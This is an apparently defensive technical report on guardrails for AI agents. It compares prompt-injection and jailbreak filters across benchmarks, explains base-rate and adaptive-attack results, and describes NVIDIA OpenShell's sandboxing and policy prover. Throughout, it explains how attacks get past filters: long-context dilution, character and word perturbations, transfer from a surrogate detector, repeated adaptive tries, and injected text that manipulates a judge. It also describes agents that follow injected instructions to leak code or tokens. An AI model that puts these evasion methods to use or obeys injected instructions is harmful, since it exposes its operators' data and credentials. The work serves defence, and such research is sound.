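
The filter blocks all three attacks at a threshold of 0.3, but it also blocks two harmless texts. At 0.7 it blocks no harmless texts but misses two attacks. No threshold gets all six right, because the researcher's warning scores higher than two of the attacks. Getting all six right would require a filter that scores every attack above every harmless text.

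A filter can be good at ranking attacks above harmless queries and still miss many attacks because its threshold is wrong. Delaunay tested injection filters on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries, half of which contained suspicious terms such as "password". With one-token answers and a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-4B detected 52% of the attacks. With a threshold chosen to allow a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 95%. But 1% of 150 queries is one or two, so that threshold depends on only a couple of borderline queries. Setting a threshold for real use would take far more harmless text, preferably from the company using the filter.

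Even a low false positive rate can be a burden. NVIDIA reports that its jailbreak detector flagged 0.42% of harmless prompts in one test and missed 4.35% of jailbreaks. At that false positive rate, 10,000 harmless messages would produce about 42 false alarms. NVIDIA also says both kinds of error affected less than 1% of the examples. This and the 4.35% figure could both be true if most of the examples were harmless, because missed jailbreaks would then be a small share of the total. For someone worried about attacks, the relevant figure is 4.35%.

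A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that a filter is right nine times out of ten. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, returns a "confidence" value with each decision model's answer. Delaunay found that this value is only the result of applying a formula to the probabilities, and that the formula changed between two versions of the program. For an input with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the older version gives a confidence of 0.632 and the newer one 0.844. If a company had set a threshold of 0.7 on this value, updating Ollama would have been enough to reverse the outcome for that input.

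### Failures that a better threshold cannot fix

A filter may process less text at once than the model it protects. Prompt Guard 2 can take in 512 tokens at a time, or fewer than 400 English words, while the agent's model may accept hundreds of thousands. Developers usually split longer text into windows, which may overlap, score each one separately and use the highest score. This works if at least one window looks malicious by itself.

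Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Prompt Overflow* (2026). For each filter, they kept only the malicious prompts that it flagged when it saw them whole, which left 1,266 of 5,000 for the larger Prompt Guard. They then embedded these prompts in much longer harmless texts. The filter missed more than 99.5% of them in one arrangement, even with overlapping windows, and between 27% and 50% in another. ProtectAI's detector caught every prompt in one version of the test and missed 92.3% in a version that differed only in the surrounding harmless text. Taking the highest score across windows doesn't help, however the windows are chosen, when each one contains too little of the instruction to score high.

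The evidence is weaker on what happens once a prompt gets past the filter. The researchers confirmed only for selected prompts that larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro, could still identify the malicious intent. Such a model may also refuse to act on the prompt, but a company that bought the filter to back up the model's own refusals would then be relying on those refusals alone. The company could reject any text longer than the filter's window, but a support email with a few quoted replies may exceed 400 words.

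A filter can also fail by running out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Delaunay gave Qwen3.5-4B up to 2,048 tokens to reason about each query before answering. The model ran out on 63 of the 300 queries, 59 of which were attacks. The test counted unfinished answers as harmless, so the detection rate fell to 55%, even though the model was right on 96.6% of the queries it finished. This can happen to judges that write out their reasoning, but not to the decision models in the audit.

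Most of the misses came from the default, which let unfinished cases through. Delaunay's counts imply that blocking every unfinished case would have raised detection to about 95% and caused four false alarms among the 150 harmless queries. NVIDIA's experimental engine handles a related failure more safely by stopping the turn if a rail cannot return a result, for instance because the service that runs it is unreachable. An attacker might then be able to halt the agent by overloading its filter, but for a company with an access token to protect, a halted agent is usually less harmful than a stolen token.

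Finally, if the filter is a language model, an attacker can write instructions to it. It has the same weakness as the agent's model. It receives the policy and the suspicious message as one sequence of text, so it may treat part of the message as an instruction about its verdict. NVIDIA acknowledges that an adversarial prompt can lead its content safety model to label unsafe content "safe". In the sample configuration for the LangChain connection, the same model does the agent's work and the self-check, so a message that misleads it in one role may well mislead it in the other.

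A separate classifier removes that shared weakness and has no instructions for an attacker to override. But its score still depends on the attacker's text, as the results for ProtectAI's detector show. Decision models are also vulnerable. Delaunay cites other researchers who added text to the input of such models inside agents and reversed their decisions, including whether to authorise an action.

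## What detection rates show, on fixed tests and against attackers who adapt

Most published detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks and harmless texts that researchers collect in advance. Every filter receives the same texts, which makes comparisons between products fair. But a person who wanted the software company's access token would try something else after a filter caught the first attack, and a fixed set doesn't adapt in this way.

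### A leaderboard of 33 systems

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The researchers worked with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. None works for a company that sells guardrails. An earlier index of 24 systems came from a vendor whose own products top most of the index's categories.

Some of the systems are guard models, trained for filtering. The others are general language models that the researchers used as judges, giving each the same short instruction to classify a text as harmful or not.

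The test of harmful requests has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories, such as cyber attacks and self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. A similar set contains models' replies. The jailbreak test has 19,049 prompts from four collections. For one collection, the researchers applied 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The prompt injection test combines two public collections, with 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless texts. The table shows selected results.

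| Test | System | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| | Lakera Guard | Guard model | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| | NVIDIA Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Guard model | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Guard model | 95.3% | 81.9% |
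| | GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| | GPT-5-mini | General model | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| | PIGuard | Guard model | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Guard model | 52% | 31% |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Guard model | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| | PIGuard | Guard model | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General model | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Guard model | 58% | 0.3% |

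The best guard models were about as accurate as the best general models on harmful requests, and guard models were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, every specialised detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, and general models such as GPT-5.2 better balanced catching attacks against flagging harmless prompts. PIGuard, a small detector that anyone can download, had the best balance on injections. The general models were at a disadvantage in that test because their instruction covered harm but did not mention injection.

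Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate on both jailbreaks and injections, but it also flagged most of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test. The researchers counted a request as harmless even when its wording resembled a jailbreak, and a vendor could reasonably argue that such wording should be flagged. One of the collections also contains 836 disguised versions of a single harmless sentence, which makes the average less reliable. However, Lakera Guard on its default settings flagged a fifth of the ordinary harmless requests in the first test, which neither point explains.

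An average detection rate can hide a near-total failure on one kind of text. In two groups of jailbreak prompts, unrelated harmless questions surround the request. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 detected under 7% of the harmful prompts in these groups. Lakera Guard detected about 92%, but flagged 41% of the harmless prompts in one group and 49% in the other. LLM Guard, Protect AI's open-source filter, detected 52% of the harmful prompts and flagged 62% to 64% of the harmless ones, so a flag from it made a prompt slightly more likely to be harmless. GPT-5.2 detected about 93% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, which shows that the two kinds can be told apart. When prompts were disguised in a different way, 17 of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test detected fewer than half of them.

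NVIDIA's model detected 98% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 61% of those about manipulating people. A customer should therefore check the detection rates for the categories that matter to its business before the overall rate.

The jailbreak and injection results come from a single run. BELLS-O also leaves out agents, multi-turn attacks and real customer traffic.

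### The same filter on different tests

Detection rates can depend more on the choice of test texts than on the choice of filter. In the injection test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model detected 93.5% of the attacks in one public collection and 22.8% in the other, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, tested three guard models on 13 public datasets of harmful content, jailbreaks, injections and harmless text. On average, IBM's Granite Guardian missed 59% of the texts it should have flagged, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49% and Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46%. On BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard missed only about 5% of harmful requests. Part of the gap is because Qwen3Guard is mainly a content moderation model, and several of the 13 datasets contain injections. A company that bought it to protect an agent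 from injections would have the same problem.

Faulkner and colleagues point out that a company often can't measure the filter on its own traffic, because privacy rules and contracts prevent staff from reading it. They had a second model predict whether each of the filter's decisions was correct. For Granite Guardian, these predictions were right about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that the filter never erred. The gains varied sharply between datasets, so the method offers a rough check and can't replace labelled examples.

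Test sets can also favour particular models by accident. In BELLS-O's first run, a small model from the French developer Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. The researchers became suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After they had another model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

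Overlap between training and test data causes a similar problem, and one vendor's comparison shows how it affects the ranking. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 35 guard models, including their own. Theirs came third overall, but two more models overtake it if the three test groups the team wrote are left out. The comparison is still useful for NVIDIA's and Meta's models, which the team had no reason to favour.

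| Guard model | English injections detected | Russian injections detected | Harmless Russian requests flagged | Harmful Russian requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 83% | 93% | 9% | 10% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 85% | 87% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66% | 53% | 7% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71% | 60% | 2% | 43% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 88% | 99.9% | 2% | 5% |

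The injection sets contain only attacks, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27% of the Russian injection set overlaps with their own model's training data, which undermines that model's 99.9% score. They also warn that NVIDIA derived part of the older Nemotron model's training data from Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset. That model had the highest score on Aegis 2.0 prompts of the 15 models in their main table. On ordinary Russian requests, the newer Nemotron model misses far fewer harmful texts than the older one but flags about twice as many harmless ones.

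The most favourable result on a fixed test comes from *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used a general-purpose model to look for injected instructions and delete them before the agent read the text. The filter was tested on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging agents, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Using GPT-4.1 as the filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 54.5% to zero. The filter missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones, while Protect AI's classifier missed 22% and flagged 28% in the same test.

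Deleting only the injected passage also let the agent carry on with the rest of the text. While under attack, it completed 72% of users' tasks, compared with 64% with no defence. But the results depended on the model and its instructions. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the contaminated texts until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. It then missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from under 0.1% to 11%. The tests also used only four standard attack templates, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

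### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the software company's agent reads 1,000,000 emails, comments and web pages in a year, and 10 of them contain an injection. If its filter detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 harmless items and 9 or 10 injections.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

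Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If π is the share of documents that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The answer depends heavily on π, which the company doesn't know. If 1% of the texts were malicious, as they might be in a public chat window during an attack, the same filter would raise about 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

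For half the alarms in the original example to be real, the filter could flag only one harmless document in about 105,000. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in BELLS-O, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms in a million harmless documents. The company would need to run about 315,000 harmless documents through a filter without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. If the rates from BELLS-O's injection test carried over to the company's documents, PIGuard would raise about 3,000 false alarms and Lakera Guard about 144,000.

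The company then has to decide how to handle the alarms. If a person checks all 10,000 at one minute each, the work takes 167 hours and finds nine or ten attacks. If the filter blocks flagged documents automatically, the agent never reads 10,000 harmless documents, some of which may be bug reports.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented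 the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

Four of the defences were filters that a company could put in front of an agent. The researchers had a language model write injections, ran each one against the protected agent and gave the model the results so it could write better ones. They allowed up to 800 tries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. In the next table, the agent's model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in one column that uses GPT-5 Mini. The median number of tries counts only the cases in which the attack succeeded.

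| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries | User's tasks completed | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Google Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed little more than half as many tasks as an unprotected one. That is a much larger loss than one would expect from PIGuard's false positive rate of 0.3% in BELLS-O. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases, with or without Prompt Guard, while the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. A buyer who tested only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe. The figures for Protect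 AI leave out some cases, so they aren't exactly comparable with the rest.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant beat each combination, while the search beat 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, and only about 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Guard.

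PromptArmor was not among the 12 defences. Its developers ran their own adaptive test, using an automated tool to evolve attack templates against the protected agent. The five best templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases. This is encouraging, but the tool may not have searched well. Against an agent with no defence, the same five templates succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates the tool had evolved without PromptArmor in place. Several of the 12 defences had also done well in their developers' adaptive tests.

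Commercial detectors have done poorly even against simpler methods. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) automatically altered 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks. Some of their methods make fixed changes to the characters, while others change words and use the detector's response to choose the next change. The table gives the average share of altered texts that each detector labelled harmless.

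| Detector | Injections, character changes | Jailbreaks, character changes | Injections, word changes | Jailbreaks, word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 60% | 63% | 13% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 73% | 3% | 13% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | 73% | – | 65% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | – | 68% | – |

These rates cover only the detectors, and an agent's model might still have refused some of the texts they missed. Most of the researchers work at Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. They told the vendors about the problems between February 2024 and April 2025, and some products may have improved since. Between versions 1 and 2 of Protect AI's detector, the miss rate fell from 77% to 20% for injections with character changes, but only from 95% to 68% for those with word changes.

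In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), of the cloud company Lambda, measured how much an attacker gains from extra rounds. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model has to keep a password secret. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts afresh each round. No separate filter is involved, so the results concern the models' own resistance.

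On the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini, so all three models would have looked nearly perfect on a benchmark that scored only that round. By the fifteenth round, the rates had reached 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. Jain and colleagues give a somewhat higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their ICML conference abstract.

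Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses, which the totals don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got the password from Opus 30 times and from Gemini 3 times. In a scenario that depended on forged authority, they beat Gemini 26 times and never beat Opus.

### Why a score is not a guarantee

These results support a general argument, which has four premises:

1. A test of limited size cannot show that a filter's miss rate is zero, even if the filter missed nothing.
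2. An attacker chooses what to send, so the attack may be unlike anything in the test.
3. An attacker can usually try more than once.
4. For some harms, one success is enough.

If all four premises hold, a filter can earn an excellent score and still let through the attack that matters. The first premise is arithmetic, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues strongly support the second. Whether the fourth holds depends on the harm, since a shop can tolerate an occasional rude reply from its chatbot, but a company can't take back a leaked access token.

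The third premise does much of the work. If a filter misses a share m of attacks and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a filter misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 14 independent tries has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one through, and 45 tries raise the chance to 90%. Against a filter that detects 99% of attacks, a 50% chance takes 69 tries, and anyone can send that many emails to a support address.

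Real attempts are seldom independent, though. An attacker who resends the same text will get the same score from most classifiers, so 14 identical emails have about the same chance of getting through as one, and slightly reworded copies may do little better. The formula then exaggerates the danger, but it understates the danger if the attacker learns from each failure.

Jain and colleagues tested directly whether the attacker learns from earlier tries. On three scenarios, they gave it up to 15 tries, with or without a record of its earlier tries and the defender's responses. It won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none of 36 without it. If the tries had been independent, the record would have made no difference. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. This comparison is better evidence of learning than the headline results, because a constant 1% chance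 of success per try would produce a success rate of about 14% over 15 independent tries, not far from the 16.8% observed against Gemini.

The 51% figure illustrates how quickly a small miss rate can add up, but it doesn't predict what a particular attacker will achieve. To predict that, a company would need to know how varied the attacker's attempts are and how much the attacker can observe.

### Replies to the argument

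Attempts take time and money, and a defender may notice them. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, filters raised the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46. Hackett and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query a detector without limit, but a vendor can limit queries. Memory also helps the defender, though a filter that scores each email separately has none. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, attackers won 31.5% of contests instead of 57.4%. They won 14.8% when the researchers also changed the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation.

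Noticing an attack is harder when false alarms are common. Fourteen tries against the filter in the earlier example would set off about 13 alarms, among 10,000 false ones. Those 13 would stand out if they all came from one sender, but an attacker can use many addresses. An attacker can also practise on a different detector. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's downloadable detector to help decide how to alter their attacks on Microsoft's Prompt Shield. For prompt injections, this raised the success rates of seven of the eight methods by up to 10 percentage points.

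Real attackers may also be weaker than researchers. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues received each filter's confidence score, but a stranger who emails the support address may never learn whether the agent read the message. Many attackers probably reuse texts they found online, and filters can be effective against those. With PIGuard in place, at most 1% of the fixed attacks in the Nasr study succeeded, whichever model the agent used. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks.

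This justifies running a filter but only weakly supports relying on one. The contest participants also had limited information and didn't know which defence they faced. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* were commercial language models, so a persistent, inventive attack no longer requires a skilled person. A company that holds something valuable should expect at least one attacker willing to make the effort.

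Defenders can adapt too. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter that collects new attacks and research papers from the web. When the filter misses a prompt but catches the harmful reply, it adds the prompt to its records. It detected 93.9% of one set of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. When it started with no records, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts.

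That is fast enough to help against an attack that spreads from one customer to another, but too slow for the first victim, who may lose a token on the fourteenth try. The filter also learns only from misses that its second check catches. Some of the attacks in the test were adapted to the model behind the filter, but Chang and colleagues did not report any that were adapted to the filter itself.

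The most important reply concerns layers. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If their errors are correlated, the benefit shrinks. For two filters with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both filters miss | Chance of at least one success in 14 independent tries |
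|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 31% |
| 1 | 5% | 51% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 roughly triples the risk compared with independent errors. The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter flags a different 1% of harmless documents, the company in the example gets nearly 20,000 false alarms.

The evidence on whether different guardrails make the same errors is mixed. PIGuard and the two Prompt Guard models all failed on the same two groups of prompts in BELLS-O, so stacking them would have helped very little there. GPT-5.2 caught most of those prompts, which suggests that it may help to combine different kinds of filter. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a sequence of attacks that had beaten one model beat the same model again in 67% of replays, but beat a different model in only 12%. That 12% is an average, and the rate depended heavily on which model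 had been beaten first. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Adding a second model may therefore help a good deal if it is stronger than the first, but hardly at all if it is weaker.

Replayed attacks are still a fixed test, so the correlation a company measures with them may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who can look for text that gets past both layers at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They don't give success rates for the combinations, so we can't tell from their study how much protection the extra filters added. A layer that doesn't judge text, such as a rule about which hosts the agent may contact, is less likely to fail for the same reason as a filter.

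## Rules enforced outside the agent: NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, enforces rules that an attacker can't change by rewording an email, such as which hosts an agent may contact. "An agent cannot govern itself," NVIDIA (2026) wrote in October, because an agent works towards its goal and may not put safety first. The company concludes that the limits belong in the infrastructure around the agent.

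Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor have guardrails built into their own software, which NVIDIA called valuable when it launched OpenShell in March 2026. But if an agent follows a stranger's instructions, the code it writes and runs may be able to change checks that run in the same process. OpenShell runs these tools unmodified and puts its own checks around them. It has less context than the tools do, because it has only the details of the file or connection a program is trying to open, and not the developer's request, such as to fix a bug.

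### Four components

NVIDIA's account of OpenShell's parts has changed with the software. The March launch post described a sandbox, a policy engine and a privacy router. The October account has four components:

- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. One gateway can serve a single laptop or a whole cluster.
- The supervisor checks each sandbox's outgoing requests against the policy and handles credentials.
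- The sandbox isolates the agent's processes and restricts the files they can reach.
- The policy prover checks whether a policy stays under a ceiling that the organisation has set.

The supervisor fetches its policy from the gateway. If a later update fails, the supervisor keeps the last working version, according to NVIDIA's documentation from June 2026. A broken connection therefore doesn't remove the sandbox's restrictions, but it would also prevent the supervisor from receiving urgent new ones.

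NVIDIA's sources differ on where the supervisor runs. The June documentation places it inside every sandbox workload, where it starts the agent as a restricted child process. The October account describes it as running "completely separate to the sandbox". Either the design changed or NVIDIA uses *sandbox* in two senses. The location matters because an agent that breaks one restriction has fewer barriers left if the supervisor shares its container.

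Credential handling may be the most useful part of OpenShell for the software company in the running example. OpenShell keeps the real access token outside the workload and gives the agent a placeholder. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real token only after a request has passed its checks. An attacker who uses an email to persuade the agent to reveal its token would therefore get only the placeholder. However, the agent can still use the token for anything the policy permits, and this arrangement does not protect a password that the agent finds in an old email.

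In the March version, the privacy router kept sensitive context with a local model and used a cloud model only when the company's policy allowed. The June documentation describes a similar job under the name *inference routing*. The agent sends its model requests to one internal address, and OpenShell forwards them to the configured model and adds the key. NVIDIA advises customers to keep model providers' own hosts off the network list, since an agent with a stolen key could otherwise contact them directly. NemoClaw, the NVIDIA package that includes OpenShell, didn't follow this advice in April. Its default list included Anthropic's and NVIDIA's model services, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*

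### The Linux mechanisms underneath

To open a file or a connection, a program must make a *system call*, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. OpenShell restricts the agent mainly through three features of the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes these features as of June 2026.

Landlock controls file access. The policy lists folders the agent may read and folders it may also change, and the kernel refuses access to all others. The restriction also covers any program the agent starts. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?*, a marketing page from March, called this design "architecturally immune to prompt injection". That is fair in a limited sense, because the kernel doesn't interpret the stranger's email, so the email's wording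 can't affect the decision.

But the immunity depends on Landlock being active, which OpenShell doesn't require by default. Under the default setting, `best_effort`, the sandbox starts without these file restrictions and logs a high-severity warning if the kernel is too old to support them or if OpenShell can't open any of the listed folders. A company that wants the stronger guarantee has to choose `hard_requirement`, which prevents the sandbox from starting in either case.

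OpenShell uses seccomp, which filters system calls, to block calls that could help a program escape, such as those for reading another process's memory or attaching a new file system. The filter blocks only the calls on its list, so a dangerous call that NVIDIA left off would go through.

A network namespace gives a group of processes its own view of the network. The agent's namespace has a single virtual cable, which leads to a proxy run by OpenShell, so even a program that ignores its proxy settings can't reach anything else. The proxy checks each connection with Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine, and refuses any that no rule allows.

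An operator, the person who runs the sandbox, can change the network rules while the agent works. To change the rules on files and processes, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one.

### A policy for the coding agent

The following policy for the coding agent uses the format in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* as of September 2026. The host and program names are invented, and the software company is called Acme.

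```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /proc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/tmp, /dev/null]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  code_host:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.codehost.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/repos/**" }
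          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/**" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/codehost
  support_mailbox:
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.acme.example
        port: 443
        path: /mcp
        protocol: mcp
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: initialize }
          - allow: { method: notifications/initialized }
          - allow: { method: tools/call, tool: search_mail }
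    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/agent
```

The policy lets the agent change files in its working folder and in `/tmp`. On the code-hosting site, the agent may read any repository (`GET`) but may send new material (`POST`) only to Acme's repositories. It may search the mailbox, but the policy gives it no tool for sending mail. Each network entry names the one program that may use it. OpenShell blocks whatever the policy omits, so the policy doesn't need to forbid other hosts.

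### One request refused, one allowed

Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to send Acme's private code to `drop.example`, and the model writes a short script to do it. OpenShell doesn't assess the email or the script. When the script opens an ordinary internet connection, the seccomp filter allows the call, and the network namespace routes the connection to the proxy. The proxy gets the program's identity from the kernel and passes it to OPA with the host and port. No entry in the policy matches, so the proxy denies the connection. The supervisor makes this decision using a fixed rule, without involving the model.

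Later the agent uploads its finished fix to Acme's repository on the code-hosting site. The supervisor decides this request too, in four steps:

1. OPA finds that the program, host and port match the `code_host` entry.
2. The proxy looks up the host's address and checks that the name doesn't lead to a forbidden internal machine.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, using a certificate that programs in the sandbox trust, and reads its method and path. A `POST` under `/repos/acme/` matches the second rule.
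4. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real access token and forwards the request.

None of these steps checks whether the uploaded code is any good, so a change that harmed Acme's customers would also pass.

The third step would stop the agent from posting in a stranger's repository on the same site, which a rule that only lists hosts could not do. This protection depends on two lines of the policy that an author could easily leave out. Without `protocol: rest`, the proxy checks only the program, host and port, and then relays whatever the program sends. Without `enforcement: enforce`, the policy uses the default, which in the June documentation was `audit`. In that mode, the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request.

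NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode because untested rules can break an agent's work. That is sensible for a trial, but a customer may forget to switch to enforcement afterward. The sample policy in NVIDIA's reference gives the agent "read-only" access to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, but omits the enforcement line. If the June default still applied in September, the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package there without blocking it.

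The mailbox entry is coarser because OpenShell can match the name of an MCP tool but not its arguments, so the agent can search the mailbox for anything, including passwords. The proxy also relays the server's replies without applying policy to them, so the stranger's email reaches the model just as it would without the runtime.

### What the policy prover establishes

Acme's security team might set a ceiling for all its coding agents and let developers write their own policies beneath it. Someone then has to check that each policy fits. The developer zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, set out the check in June 2026. An action *x* is a combination of a program, a host, a port, a method, a path and similar details. If P(*x*) means that the proposed policy allows the action and C(*x*) that the ceiling allows it, the question is whether

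∃*x*: P(*x*) ∧ ¬C(*x*)

This formula is true if the policy allows any action that the ceiling doesn't. OpenShell gives it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that there are none.

Suppose the ceiling allows `POST` only to paths that start with `/repos/acme/`, and a developer proposes `/repos/**`. Z3 searches for a path that starts with `/repos/` but not with `/repos/acme/`. It can return `/repos/stranger/app/issues`, which gives a reviewer a specific action to understand. If the two rules were swapped, Z3 would search for a path that starts with `/repos/acme/` but not with `/repos/`. No such path exists, so the policy would be within the ceiling.

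The next table adapts more of the developers' cases to the running example.

| Ceiling | Proposed rule | An action that exceeds the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues of one repository | Read all Acme repositories | Reading the payroll system's code |
| Read any repository | Write to any repository | Posting in a stranger's repository |
| `api.codehost.example` | `*.codehost.example` | Contacting `files.codehost.example` |
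| Only the program `/usr/bin/codehost` | Any program in `/usr/bin` | A general download tool using the same access |
| Inspected read requests to the site | The same host, without the `protocol` line | Sending any data at all to the site |

The last row shows why a formal check is better than a quick reading. Deleting a line removes the inspection of methods and paths, so the policy permits far more, even though the shorter version looks harmless.

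The proof covers only what the developers have modelled. zredlined (2026) published a draft of the ceiling check in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*. The draft handled plain connections, web requests and the related WebSocket protocol, but didn't yet handle rules that forbid specific requests, ranges of internet addresses or MCP tools. For these it returned "unsupported" instead of approving the policy, which is the safe way to fail, but it could not have approved Acme's mailbox entry. By October, NVIDIA presented the prover on its product page as a working component, but still limited its claim to "modeled permissions".

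The model must also interpret each rule as the enforcing engine does. In the June test list, `issues/*` matches only one more path segment, but in the September reference, `*` can match across slashes. If the prover and the engine differed in this way, the proof could miss actions that the engine allows.

NVIDIA is changing OpenShell's policy language to Amazon's Cedar. Raman (2026) explained in November, in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, that this is partly because comparison between Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches a yes or no. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, also connects the prover with earlier proofs about access policies at AWS. Raman expects Cedar to open a path to "temporal" policies, which concern the order of actions. The September format has no field for a rule such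 as "send nothing after reading a secret file".

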